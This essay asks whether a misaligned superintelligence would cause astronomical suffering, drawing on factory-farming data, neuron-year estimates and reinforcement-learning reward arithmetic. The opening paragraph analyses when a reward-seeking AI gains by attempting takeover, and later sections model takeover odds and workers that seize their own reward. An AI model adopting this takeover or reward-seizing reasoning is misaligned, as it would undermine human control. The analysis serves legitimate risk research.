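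Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes that developers give an AI whose goal takes few resources to satisfy the score it wants, so long as they don't catch it doing anything dangerous. Suppose the AI gets 99 per cent of what it wants by cooperating and is 90 per cent sure that the developers will keep their promise. It then gains by attempting a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89 per cent. A superintelligence might well be that confident. Both posts conclude that reward-seeking AIs far more powerful than humans would probably not stay under control, and taking power could be the most reliable way to secure even a goal that needs few resources.

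An AI that took over for this reason would be close to Gloor's protector, except that many reward-seekers care only about the score on their current task. Once that score is safe, they have no reason to fill a galaxy with guards. Redwood Research also warns that such motives may turn into longer-term ones while an AI is in use. Present systems are therefore decent evidence that training can produce satiable goals, but much weaker evidence that it can produce lasting ones that would call for endless precautions.

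### A small share of a very large total

Even a maximizer would devote some resources to research and planning. Gloor argued that a small portion of the resources available in space would be enough to produce an astronomical amount of suffering. We can write his argument as a product:

total suffering = (share of resources used in ways that involve suffering) × (total resources) × (suffering per unit of resources).

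We can compare the result with Earth's history in neuron-years, a crude unit equal to one nerve cell living for one year. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* (2018) estimates that animals have lived a total of between 10³² and 7 × 10³² neuron-years. The lower figure assumes that the number of neurons has stayed at today's level since insects evolved about 470 million years ago, and the higher one assumes that it has varied in proportion to the total mass of plants and animals. Either could be wrong by a factor of ten. We will err on the side of overstating Earth's suffering by using the higher figure and counting every neuron-year as suffering.

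Suppose that an AI controls a single galaxy as bright as 10¹⁰ Suns and uses a trillionth of its output, or 3.8 × 10²⁴ watts, to run minds that suffer. If each mind has as many neurons as a human brain, about 86 billion, and uses the 100 kilowatts we allowed per person, the AI can run 3.8 × 10¹⁹ of them. Together they live through about 3.3 × 10³⁰ neuron-years every year and pass the total for all of Earth's history in a little over two centuries. If they suffer only 1 per cent of the time, it takes about 21,000 years, which is still a short time in the life of a galaxy.

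Counting human lives leads to a similar conclusion. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) puts the expected number of future lives at around 10³⁰, most of them digital, and at around 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions about expansion into space. A trillionth of the lower number is 10¹⁶, which is a hundred thousand times the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

#### Total resources

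The AI might never leave the solar system. Ord notes that a spacecraft travelling between groups of galaxies would have to survive for millions of years and still be able to slow down and build an outpost on arrival. If the AI had only the Sun's output, a trillionth of it would take about two trillion years to match Earth's history, far longer than the Sun will shine. To match it within five billion years, the AI would have to use about four parts in ten billion, close to the share of sunlight that Earth receives today.

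Eight billion people have about 7 × 10²⁰ neurons between them. If they were the only sufferers, an AI would have to keep them in misery for a trillion years to match the same figure. By this measure, suffering on an astronomical scale requires an AI to make new minds, however terribly it might treat existing people.

#### The share

An AI with a billion times the territory might not use a billion times as many minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik thinks that building paperclip factories on many different planets would take general, adaptive intelligence, but that the finished factories might run on simple, fixed routines with a few supervisors. He expects the AI to devote at least "a few planets' worth of computing power" to science and strategy.

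A task that takes a few planets need not take more as the AI's territory grows. Three planets that each ran on as much sunlight as the Earth receives would take well over a billion years to match Earth's history at 100 kilowatts per mind. The scale argument is much stronger for tasks that the AI has to repeat wherever it goes, such as adapting to new planets or defending distant outposts that cannot wait millions of years for instructions. It is also stronger for a protector, which keeps adding precautions for as long as it has resources.

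#### Suffering per unit

This factor is the most uncertain of the three. Neurons are a poor measure of suffering, and roundworms with about 300 neurons each may account for much of Earth's total. If only vertebrates can suffer, the total for Earth's history falls to between 1.5 × 10³¹ and 5.3 × 10³¹ neuron-years, and the AI in the example exceeds it in 5 to 16 years instead of two centuries.

The factor could also be zero, because digital minds may be unable to suffer or an AI may have no use for the kind that can. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggested that a superintelligence might eliminate consciousness for efficiency. She reasoned that consciousness in humans accompanies new tasks that need attention, and little would be new to such an AI. Tomasik is sympathetic to the general idea. Gloor, however, took the many sentient minds produced by evolution as weak evidence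 that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer.

Astronomical suffering by this route requires both that digital minds can suffer and that an AI would keep using such minds as it expanded. If either condition is false, no amount of resources would produce it. Suppose each condition has a one in ten chance of being true, independently of the other. Then the chance of astronomical suffering by this route is 1 per cent. If the AI controls a billion galaxies instead of one, the suffering in that 1 per cent of cases becomes a billion times greater, but the chance of it remains 1 per cent.

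## Factory farming and suffering as a by-product

Factory farming is the best-documented case of mass suffering that almost nobody wants for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it plausible that factory farming has caused a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history. An AI indifferent to people might cause suffering in the same way if the conditions that produced factory farming also applied to it.

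### The number of animals

Slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, about eleven for every person alive, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses United Nations data. The total rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Most of the animals were chickens.

Fish are harder to count because official statistics record them by weight. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that 130 billion farmed fish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The annual number rose nine-fold between 1990 and 2019. Fishcount also estimates that fishing boats catch 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year, but those fish live free until capture. Green Queen, a food news site, reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, as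 do 94 per cent of all farmed animals, including fish.

### How producers raise a broiler chicken

Broilers are chickens raised for meat. At 56 days old, a typical broiler of 1957 weighed just under a kilogram, while a commercial breed from 2005 weighed 4.2 kilograms, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. Selective breeding accounts for almost 90 per cent of the increase in growth between the 1950s and the 1990s.

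The European Chicken Commitment is a voluntary standard that requires slower-growing breeds and more space. The table compares it with conventional production on Dutch farms. The costs come from Wageningen University & Research's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system on economics*, and the flock figures come from *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, Faunalytics' summary of the same study.

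| Practice | Gain for the producer | Effect on the bird | Extra cost of relief per kg of live bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing breeds | A 2.8 kg bird in 42 days instead of 49, on 12 per cent less feed | Lameness, heart and lung disease, heat stress | 6.8 cents for feed |
| Crowded barns | 20.7 birds per square metre instead of 14.6 | Heat stress, little room to move | 10.1 cents for housing and labour |
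| Rationed feed for parent birds | Parents that live long enough to breed | Chronic hunger | Comes with slower-growing parents |

Broilers go lame because their muscles grow faster than their bones and their heavy breasts upset their balance. Their fast metabolism also produces extra heat, and a bird in a packed barn has little room to lift its wings to cool down. The parent birds carry the same genes for fast growth. They would become obese and less fertile if they ate freely, so producers restrict their feed, sometimes to one meal every two days.

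The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group, estimates how long farm animals spend at different levels of pain. "Disabling" pain is continuously distressing and prevents any enjoyment. In *The Better Chicken Commitment*, the institute estimates that a slower-growing broiler kept to a standard like the Commitment is spared at least 33 hours of disabling pain (range 13 to 53). That is about two thirds of the disabling pain a conventional broiler experiences, which totals roughly 50 hours in a six-week life. A fast-growing mother bird experiences at least 2,000 hours of disabling pain from hunger alone.

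These estimates depend on limited evidence. Very few studies have followed lameness over time, and nobody has published a survey of how lame slower-growing birds are in commercial flocks. For the milder category of "hurtful" pain, the estimates range from 260 fewer hours to 99 more, so the slower-growing breed might spend more time in that kind of pain.

By the removal test, all this suffering is a by-product, like the distress of the hen in the battery cage. Some of it comes with problems that lower output. Conventional Dutch flocks lose 3.5 per cent of their birds, compared with 2.5 per cent for slower-growing flocks, and need at least five times as many doses of antibiotics. Producers would prefer healthier birds, but fast growth earns them more than it loses them. An efficient producer can therefore keep causing suffering that reduces its output, if whatever causes the suffering also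 brings a larger gain.

### The price of relief

The Wageningen study found that the switch would raise the average cost of a kilogram of chicken meat across six European countries from 237 to 284 cents, or by 19 per cent. In *Costs and implications of the European Chicken Commitment in the EU*, Gittins, Douglas and Townsend (2024) estimated an increase of 37.5 per cent. They were working for the European poultry industry's trade association, and they assumed that slower-growing birds yield 11 per cent less meat for their weight. They also calculated that a barn would produce 44 per cent less meat per square metre each year.

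Even on the industry's figures, the switch would cost only 60 cents more per bird. If it spares the bird 33 hours of disabling pain, each hour of relief costs a little under two cents. Across the institute's full range of 13 to 53 hours, the cost is between one and five cents per hour. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare*, give a wider range, which Sentient Media reports as 15 to 100 hours of suffering averted per bird for about a dollar more per kilogram of meat.

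Most people would think two cents a very low price for an hour without severe pain, but chickens can't pay it, and sparing them the pain earns little for the people who could. Lusk, Thompson and Weimer (2019), in *The Cost and Market Impacts of Slow-Growth Broilers*, estimated that converting the whole American industry would cost producers $3.1 billion a year and consumers $450 million. Consumers would have to be willing to pay 10.8 per cent more to make up the producers' loss. Researchers at London's Royal Veterinary College interviewed 30 people familiar with the British version of the standard and found that one of the main reasons for its slow adoption was a mismatch between what shoppers understand and what they buy.

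### Four conditions

Factory farming happened because four conditions held together:

1. The product comes from the bodies of sentient beings.
2. No cheaper substitute exists.
3. Relieving the suffering costs more than it returns.
4. Nobody with enough power objects strongly enough.

#### A superintelligence and people

The third and fourth conditions would probably hold for people living under a misaligned superintelligence. Treating people well takes resources, and the AI would recover them only if it needed healthy, cooperative people. After a takeover, no human could force it to do better. Any remaining pressure to treat people better would have to come from other AIs or from some small preference of its own.

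The first two conditions are much less likely to hold. A superintelligence would need to want something that only human bodies could provide. It might want forced labour, but only until it had enough robots. Humans are also poorly suited to selective breeding, because a generation takes more than twenty years. Breeders took about half a century to make broiler chickens grow four times as fast, even though a broiler is ready for slaughter in six weeks. If an AI wanted better workers than the people it had captured, building them would be much faster than breeding them.

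#### A superintelligence and the minds it builds

For minds that the AI builds, the product is computation, and the first condition holds only if the useful computation is sentient. If it is, a substitute would be another program that does the same work without suffering. Such a program may well exist, but the AI might never look for it. Chicken breeders who selected for weight and feed efficiency also caused lameness without intending to. An AI that selected its worker programs only for performance could produce distress in the same way. If it had a reason to remove that distress, it would be much better able than a chicken breeder to find the cause and eliminate it.

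An AI might also be able to relieve suffering with a one-time effort. A farmer who switches to a slower-growing breed pays the extra 60 cents for every bird, but an AI could redesign a worker program once and copy the improved version. If the redesign took a million units of resources and the AI ran a trillion copies, relief would take a millionth of a unit per copy. An AI with even a slight dislike of suffering would probably do that. But if the painless version ran 1 per cent slower, the AI would lose 1 per cent of its output for as long as it used the program, and a slight dislike might not be enough. An AI with no dislike of suffering would redesign the program only if that improved performance.

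The fourth condition would hold more fully for worker programs inside an AI's own systems than it does for farm animals. Campaigners have persuaded many egg producers to move hens from cages to aviaries, a change that the Welfare Footprint Institute estimates spares each hen about 275 hours of disabling pain. The worker programs would have no outside campaigners, and the AI would decide whether they could complain.

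### Laziness and better technology

One hopeful view of the future is that people usually cause suffering out of laziness rather than cruelty. The easiest way to do something rarely requires suffering, so people should move towards painless methods as technology improves. Many people will also make a small effort to prevent suffering, and the effort required should shrink. Some shoppers pay extra for humane meat or slave-free chocolate, but no comparable group pays extra for cruelty.

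The decline of working horses is one example. On the same view, slavery became easier to abolish once machines could do more of the work, although the cotton gin, also a labour-saving machine, had earlier made American slavery more profitable. Technology has not helped chickens so far. Farmers once had to let them outside because the birds ran short of vitamin D without sunlight. Vitamin supplements removed that need, and antibiotics let farmers pack the birds more tightly. The easiest way to farm them became crueller as a result, and the easiest way to produce the same food could become kind again only if something replaced the chicken.

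#### Cultivated meat

Cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells without raising an animal, is the most direct test of this argument. Companies have made technical progress. In 2025 several said that the liquid they grow cells in cost $0.20 a litre or less, over 99 per cent below its price a few years earlier, according to GFI's *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026). An Australian company, Vow, began producing in a 20,000-litre tank.

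Sales of cultivated meat are still tiny. In 2025, a natural grocer in California became the first shop in the United States to stock a cultivated meat product, though only for a limited time, and a few restaurants served cultivated salmon. Investment fell from $139 million in 2024 to $73.9 million in 2025, and the number of specialized companies fell from 155 to 142. These figures come from the Good Food Institute (GFI), which promotes these products and so has little reason to exaggerate the industry's problems.

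Seven companies have permission to sell cultivated meat, and it is legal in Singapore, Australia and most of the United States. But eight American states have passed bans. Stone, Christopherson and Whitest's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* lists Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Texas and South Dakota, whose temporary ban runs from July 2026 to June 2031. The Texas and Indiana bans expire in 2027 unless lawmakers renew them. St. James reports in *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* that Mississippi has also become the first state to ban cultivated dairy products.

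Hardly anyone in Texas was eating lab-grown meat when the state passed its ban. According to The Texas Tribune's *Only one restaurant in Texas sells lab-grown meat. Lawmakers banned it anyway* (2025), a single sushi restaurant in Austin began serving cultivated salmon the month after the vote, and lawmakers had acted out of concern for traditional livestock markets. Mortazavi's *Meat Is Dead* (2026) attributes the state bans largely to economic protectionism and partly to deeper cultural anxieties.

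Buyers have reservations too. In a Singapore experiment that GFI describes, everyone ate ordinary chicken nuggets, but the researchers told some participants the nuggets were cultivated. Those participants accepted the nuggets less readily. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level for ordinary chicken. In a survey of four European countries, 59 per cent of people said they would not buy cultivated meat if it were more expensive.

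This is consistent with the argument about laziness, which predicts a switch only once the painless product is at least as easy and cheap. Cultivated meat has not reached that point. But price and effort are only part of the explanation, because people can object to a substitute as well as to suffering, and producers threatened by the substitute can get it banned.

#### Whether AI would end factory farming

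*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 32 per cent chance that AI will end factory farming if humans survive in their present form. This figure is the product of an 80 per cent chance that advanced AI makes cultivated meat workable and a 40 per cent chance that cultivated meat or something similar then supplies most meat. Another blogger put the second chance at 70 per cent, which would give 56 per cent overall.

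The essay gives the lower figure mainly because AI would also make animal farming cheaper. Robots could run the barns, and better genetics could improve the animals. If a year's supply of animal meat cost a millionaire $10 and cultivated meat cost $10.25, the millionaire would buy whichever he preferred, and many people prefer what seems natural. The essay suggests that a rich society might also treat its farm animals much better, since doing so would cost almost nothing, but it notes that people already neglect many improvements that would cost almost nothing.

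One reader replied that a company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat, instead of making the planet habitable for human miners. Another commenter doubts that biological humans will last into the far future, but thinks there is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that only biological beings can be conscious. If so, the commenter expects space probes to seed other planets with biological civilizations, and considers even a low probability of factory farms across the galaxy very important. Whether factory farming spreads into space therefore depends largely on whether people like us will still be making the decisions.

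That affects how much we can infer about a superintelligence from cultivated meat. An AI that had seized all power would have no livestock lobby to satisfy, and a paperclip maximizer would have no attachment to traditional methods. The argument from laziness should therefore apply better to such an AI than it has to us. It would fail if the AI's goals required real people, just as some diners insist on real meat, or if minds that suffer were the easiest tools for some task.

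### Less capable AIs

If people use animals because they can't yet build a replacement, an AI might use people for the same reason. This suggests that, among AIs able to defeat humanity, the less capable ones would cause more suffering. A highly capable AI could kill everyone in days, while a weaker one would have to fight a long war with cruder methods and might need people as workers or as subjects for studying human behavior.

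The gap would also matter for an AI with some distorted preference about people. Humans like dogs but castrate them, confine them and breed them into shapes that cause lifelong pain. If humans could get the same companionship from something they had built, they might leave dogs alone. An AI's training could similarly leave it wanting something that resembles human company or approval, without caring about human welfare. A weak AI would have to get this from actual people, while a strong one could build a substitute it preferred.

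This doesn't mean that suffering falls steadily as AI improves, because an AI that can't defeat humanity can't do any of this on a large scale. We have to multiply the chance of a takeover by the suffering it would cause. The following numbers are invented, with suffering in arbitrary units:

| Capability of the AI | Chance of takeover | Suffering if it takes over | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
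| Low | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Middle | 50% | 40 | 20 |
| High | 90% | 5 | 4.5 |

As AI becomes more capable, there would be less suffering after a takeover, but expected suffering rises before it falls because a takeover also becomes more likely to succeed. Expected suffering is highest when AI is strong enough to take over but still needs people. If this pattern holds, delaying an alignment failure until AI is more capable would reduce suffering, even if the delay did nothing to prevent the failure.

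The history of farming gives more evidence for the rising part of the curve than for the falling part. Since 1957, humans have become far more capable and have used that capability to raise more chickens, which grow faster and suffer more. The history of working horses shows that a fall is possible. Cultivated meat might eventually bring a similar fall for chickens, but the number of animals killed was still growing in 2024.

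#### Warning shots

A weaker AI's takeover attempt is also more likely to fail, or to do visible damage before it succeeds. That might frighten governments into preventing every later takeover, in which case an early failure would be better than a late one. The capability argument avoids this objection only if we assume that the AI wins. To decide whether to hope for an early or a late failure, we also have to consider the possibility that it loses.

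Using the numbers above, suppose that a failure at the middle level leads to 40 units of suffering unless people heed the warning, which they do with probability w, and that a failure at the high level always leads to 5. The early failure is then better only if

(1 − w) × 40 < 5,

which requires w to be above 87.5 per cent. But this treats the deaths of eight billion people as irrelevant. If we count them as another 100 units of harm in either kind of takeover, the condition becomes (1 − w) × 140 < 105, and w only has to be above 25 per cent. Someone who cares about extinction as well as suffering should therefore be much more willing to take the chance of a warning.

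#### Replacements that can suffer

The capability argument also assumes that an AI stops causing suffering when it stops using people, but whatever replaces them might also be sentient. An AI that builds artificial workers instead of enslaving people avoids the human suffering, but it may cause far more suffering among the workers it builds.

Suppose a middling AI keeps all eight billion people in misery for ten years before it can replace them. That would be 80 billion years of suffering. The AI in the earlier example, which used a trillionth of one galaxy's output, could run 3.8 × 10¹⁹ minds. If they all suffered, they would reach the same total in less than a tenth of a second. If only one in a million did, it would take about 18 hours.

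## Pain as a signal for learning and control

Artificial workers would need some way to avoid damage and learn from their mistakes. Animals do much of this through pain, so a superintelligence might build workers that feel pain too. It would have a reason to do so only if animals benefit from the feeling itself, and not just from a signal that accompanies it.

### What pain does in animals

Pain makes an animal pull away from whatever is hurting it and helps it tell where the injury is and how bad it is. Williams (2023), in *Pain*, also describes how, over the following days, the animal guards the wound, rests, watches for threats and avoids places like the one where it got hurt. Pain also interrupts other activities, which would be disastrous for an animal that has to flee, so the brain can reduce pain when the animal needs to move.

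In an experiment on squid, researchers removed part of one arm from some of the animals, with or without an anaesthetic, and then exposed the squid to predatory fish, which preferred to attack the injured ones. Squid injured without an anaesthetic became more sensitive, stayed more alert and started defending themselves earlier. According to *Neuroimmune Pain and Its Manipulation by Pathogens*, injured squid that lacked this sensitivity were more likely to be eaten. But the anaesthetic blocked the nerve signals along with any pain, so the experiment shows that the signals protect squid but doesn't show whether feeling pain adds any benefit.

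Pain can also outlast its usefulness. Mice with lasting nerve pain are much more likely than other mice to take a longer route to a reward when the short one smells of fox. The longer route wastes effort unless there are foxes nearby. In people, pain that continues after an injury has healed often leads to inactivity and low motivation, and Williams describes it as a major cause of disability.

### People who feel no pain

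A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin and colleagues, 2010) describes three girls of normal intelligence from one Bedouin family, aged 15, 5 and 3. They had burned themselves, broken bones, lost toes and bitten off the tips of their tongues, all with little distress. A British girl with the same condition broke a bone in her foot at age four. Doctors mistook the redness for an infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. Injuries like these help to shorten affected children's lives, according to *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl*.

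Other kinds of warning can partly replace the pain these children don't feel. By the age of five, the British girl had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. She also got upset when she saw blood. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman who was 66 before doctors noticed that she hardly felt pain. She was active and cheerful, and scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression. But she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning, and one of her hips had degenerated severely without hurting.

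These cases show how dangerous it is to have no alarm, but not what would happen to someone with a painless alarm that was as fast as pain and as hard to ignore. Smell is a poor substitute because it arrives after the burn has started. A robot could have a heat sensor in its hand and a rule that makes it let go of a hot object before it does anything else.

### From animal pain to suffering subroutines

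Sotala and Gloor suggest that pain may be the simplest solution to the problem it solves, since it evolved. A superintelligence might then build workers that feel pain, if that were the most efficient way to make them behave as it wanted. But evolution can only modify existing animals in small steps, each of which has to work, while a superintelligence could start again with a different design. The fact that pain evolved is therefore good evidence that it works, but much weaker evidence that nothing painless would work as well.

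The workers could also be pieces of software. A subroutine is a packaged piece of code that does one task, such as sorting a list. In *What are suffering subroutines* (Reducing Suffering), Brian Tomasik treats subroutines as very simple agents whose goal is to do their task. When an operating system stops a program before it finishes, the computer as a whole may run better, but the program fails at its goal. Tomasik compares this to the citizens of a country simulating a brain by telephoning one another. The simulated brain could be happy while the citizens are tired and miserable. An AI could likewise be achieving its own goals very well while some of its parts suffered.

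The philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that intelligence itself may require suffering. "We are smart because we hurt", wrote Metzinger (2015), in *What If They Need To Suffer?*, and he asked whether good AI would also need fragile hardware and a dangerous environment. He proposed four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it can experience a state as its own.
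- It can have negative states, and these become part of that self-model.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and cannot distance itself from them.

On Metzinger's account, a machine must meet all four of these conditions to suffer, so a designer could prevent suffering by removing any one of them. For example, a robot could register damage to its arm and protect the arm without having any model of itself as the one who is hurt. Metzinger doesn't know whether such a robot would be as intelligent as one that can suffer.

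#### Why workers might have only negative emotions

Sotala and Gloor also give a reason why an AI might build workers that feel bad but never feel good. They draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who proposed that negative emotions prompt specific responses, while positive emotions prompt a much wider range of behaviour. Fear makes us want to escape, for example, and disgust makes us want to get rid of something. Joy makes us playful, and over time play builds skills, strength and friendships.

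An AI that wanted to stay in control might have little use for workers who build up strength and friendships of their own. It could supply whatever they needed for their tasks, and need them only to respond correctly when something went wrong. If Fredrickson is right, such workers might have negative emotions and almost no positive ones.

But a fixed response doesn't need an emotion. If the AI already knows that a worker should back away from heat, it can program the worker to do so. Emotions would be more useful to a worker that has to weigh many dangers in unfamiliar places, but that worker would also benefit from exploring and learning new skills, which is what Fredrickson thinks positive emotions are for. The argument is strongest for jobs that require flexible responses to danger but little flexibility otherwise, and there may not be many of them.

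### Rewards below zero

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, a program tries actions and receives a number, its reward, after each one. It then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers often give negative rewards for mistakes, but the program would usually behave the same way if every reward were positive. The negative sign alone is therefore not a good reason to think of these rewards as pain.

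Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If a program receives rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the value of its policy, or way of behaving, is the expected total

V = E[r₀ + d·r₁ + d²·r₂ + …].

If we add a constant c to every reward, the new value is

V + c(1 + d + d² + …) = V + c/(1 − d).

The added term is the same for every policy. Whichever policy was best before is still best, and by the same margin.

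Suppose a worker receives 0 for each correct step and −1 for each mistake, with d = 0.9. Adding 1 to every reward turns these into 1 and 0, and raises every value by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Worker | Value with rewards 0 and −1 | Value with rewards 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 0 | 10 |
| Makes a mistake on every second step, starting with the first | −5.26 | 4.74 |
| Always makes a mistake | −10 | 0 |

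The first worker in the table never gets a reward above zero in the first version, and the last worker never gets a reward below zero in the second, but the incentive to avoid mistakes is the same. An AI that trains its workers this way therefore does not need negative rewards as such.

#### Tasks that the worker can end

The derivation assumes that the rewards continue forever, or for a length of time the worker can't change. If the worker decides when the task ends, adding a constant to every reward can change what it does. Suppose it gets −1 for every step until it finishes, and nothing afterwards. With d = 0.9, finishing in two steps is worth −1.9 and finishing in five is worth about −4.1, so the worker finishes as soon as it can. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, it gets 1 per step until it finishes. Two steps are then worth 1.9 and five are worth about 4.1, so it takes longer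 to finish.

The designer can solve this by rewarding the worker for the time it saves. Adding 2 to each reward forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so a reward of 20 on completion makes up for the additions the worker misses by finishing. Finishing in two steps is worth 1.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.1, and finishing in five is worth 15.9. The worker hurries again, and none of its rewards is negative.

#### Learning in practice

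Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that standard methods performed much worse with such a constant added. The program has to learn the large number that the constant adds to every value before it can distinguish the small differences between actions. With d = 0.999, adding 1 to each reward raises every value by 1,000. Subtracting the average reward removed the problem. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested this subtraction on a range of algorithms, using simulated robots and Atari video games, and found that it improved or maintained performance in all of them.

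Subtracting the average reward leaves some rewards below zero unless they are all the same. If a worker makes a mistake once in every hundred steps, its rewards become 0.01 for a correct step and −0.99 for a mistake, whether they started as 0 and −1 or as 1 and 0. If negative rewards were painful, efficient training would involve pain. So the argument that pain is unnecessary can't depend only on the freedom to add a constant to every reward.

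#### Why the sign does not settle what is felt

Tomasik points out that the sign of a program's rewards can't be what separates pleasure from pain if we can shift all the rewards up or down without changing the program's behaviour. A program may feel nothing whether its reward is −8 or +5.

Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* quotes an objection by the computer scientist Len Schubert. In his example, a robot gets a reward of 0 when it is healthy, −1 when it is injured and cares for its injury, and −2 when it neglects the injury. Adding 3 to each reward supposedly makes all its feelings positive, but the robot behaves as before. If it used to cry for help when injured, it still does. Schubert concluded that the pain does not seem to have been removed.

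We also can't simply reward the robot for looking after its injuries. If caring for an injury brought more reward than being healthy, the robot would injure itself to get the reward for care. Adding the same constant to every reward avoids that problem, but only because it doesn't change the robot's behavior.

Tomasik agrees with Schubert because, as a functionalist, he thinks mental states depend on what they do inside a system. On that view, relabelling a reward can't turn agony into bliss. The derivation therefore refutes one argument that an AI's workers would have to suffer, namely that learning requires negative numbers. It doesn't show that the AI could get the same behaviour from workers that don't suffer, which would be possible only if their internal workings were different.

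### Whether suffering makes learners faster

Some experiments suggest that punishment teaches faster than reward. In studies from 1912 and 1926 that Tomasik cites, rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone. Negative feedback also worked better than positive feedback in early experiments where people sorted things into two categories.

Several researchers thought that this was because negative feedback carried more information. Suppose there are two categories, A and B, and you guess that a shape belongs in A. If you are told you are wrong, you know that your rule has failed and that the answer is B. If you are told you are right, your rule may still be wrong, because you could have been lucky. With four categories, "wrong" leaves three possible answers, so negative feedback loses some of its advantage. A 1956 study with four categories found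 no difference between the two kinds of feedback.

Bees learn faster when experimenters punish their wrong choices as well as rewarding their right ones. Two signals carry more information than one, which may explain the difference. If so, the bees benefited from the information rather than the unpleasantness, and an AI could give its workers the same information without hurting them. These experiments don't rule out that unpleasantness helps animals to learn, perhaps by getting their attention. But an AI could make its workers pay more attention to their mistakes by giving those mistakes more weight in training.

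Suffering might also motivate work, apart from any role in learning. Sotala and Gloor report that Bostrom imagined a future in which uploaded human brains work constantly, and observed that we can't be sure happy minds would be more productive than anxious or unhappy ones. The economist Robin Hanson expects such uploads to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that his argument depends on what is profitable also happening to be good for the uploads. The worry is more serious for uploads than for workers built from scratch, because an upload inherits a human brain's way of motivating itself. An AI that used uploads would have to find out which moods make them work best. If it designed its own workers instead, it would not need to give them moods unless that turned out to be the easiest way to get the work done.

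### Whether suffering makes workers obedient

Metzinger describes suffering as a state that a system wants to end and cannot detach itself from. A worker that suffers has a reason to make the suffering stop, whether by doing its job or, if it can, by tampering with its own sensors, switching itself off or disabling whoever is hurting it.

The table above can illustrate this. Suppose a worker makes a mistake on every second step and can't do any better, but can switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0. If a correct step earns 0 and a mistake earns −1, carrying on is worth −5.26, so the worker switches itself off. If a correct step earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, carrying on is worth 4.74, so it stays on. An AI that wants its workers to keep running therefore has a reason to prefer positive rewards. If it wants them to shut down as soon as they finish, it may prefer negative ones.

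Positive rewards have a similar problem, since a worker might seize control of its own reward instead of working for it. Neither positive nor negative rewards make a worker obedient unless the AI also prevents cheating. Once it does, the worker's incentive comes from the difference in reward between good and bad results, which the AI can make as large as it likes without using negative rewards.

### Painless ways to do the same work

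David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through genetic engineering, argues that minds could be guided by gradients of well-being, feeling wonderful all the time but a little less so when something is going wrong. *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering* (Pearce, 2019) puts the present human range of feeling at −10 to +10 and imagines descendants whose range is +70 to +100. A drop from +90 to +75 could still warn them of danger. Pearce calls such dips the functional analogues of disappointment.

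The numbers are only schematic, and Schubert's objection applies if only the numbers change. But Pearce has real differences between people in mind. In Pearce and Joy's interview *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), he proposes studying unusually happy people such as Jo Cameron, the Scottish patient with the painless hip. Her case supports him more on mood than on warning signals, given how often she burned herself. As Tomasik notes, people with very different usual moods can hold down similar jobs, so at least some of people's suffering isn't needed for their work.

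An AI that already knows how to do a task could also avoid trial and error by writing the solution into the worker. A worker on an unfamiliar planet would still meet surprises, but it could record that a slope is slippery and plan a new route, much as a navigation system plans around a closed road, without a signal that punishes it for slipping.

A third option is to train one worker and copy it. Suppose training takes a billion mistakes and each causes one second of pain, or about 32 years in total. If the AI then makes a trillion copies that learn nothing more and feel no pain in use, the total stays at 32 years, or a thousandth of a second per copy. But if each copy keeps learning and has one painful second a year, each year adds almost 32,000 years of pain. Most of the suffering would therefore come from learning while the workers are in use, so a painless design would help most there.

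#### The time it takes to find them

Even an AI that cared about suffering might not look for these alternatives if it was in a hurry. Sotala and Gloor give the example of an AI that follows classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering. By one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. If developing painless robots took an extra week, the AI would count a loss of about 6 × 10¹⁹ lives, and it might send robots that suffer instead. It could replace them with a painless model later, so this argument gives more reason to expect temporary suffering than permanent suffering.

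### The energy that pleasure and pain use

Another reason to prefer one kind of signal would be that it uses less energy. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that enjoyment and suffering use energy in animals, which is why we feel neutral most of the time. If signals use energy in proportion to their strength, it makes sense to save them for rare events. A worker that succeeds 99 times out of 100 would need 99 units of reward for its successes, but only one unit of punishment for its failure. The energy saved by using punishment instead of reward grows as workers fail less often.

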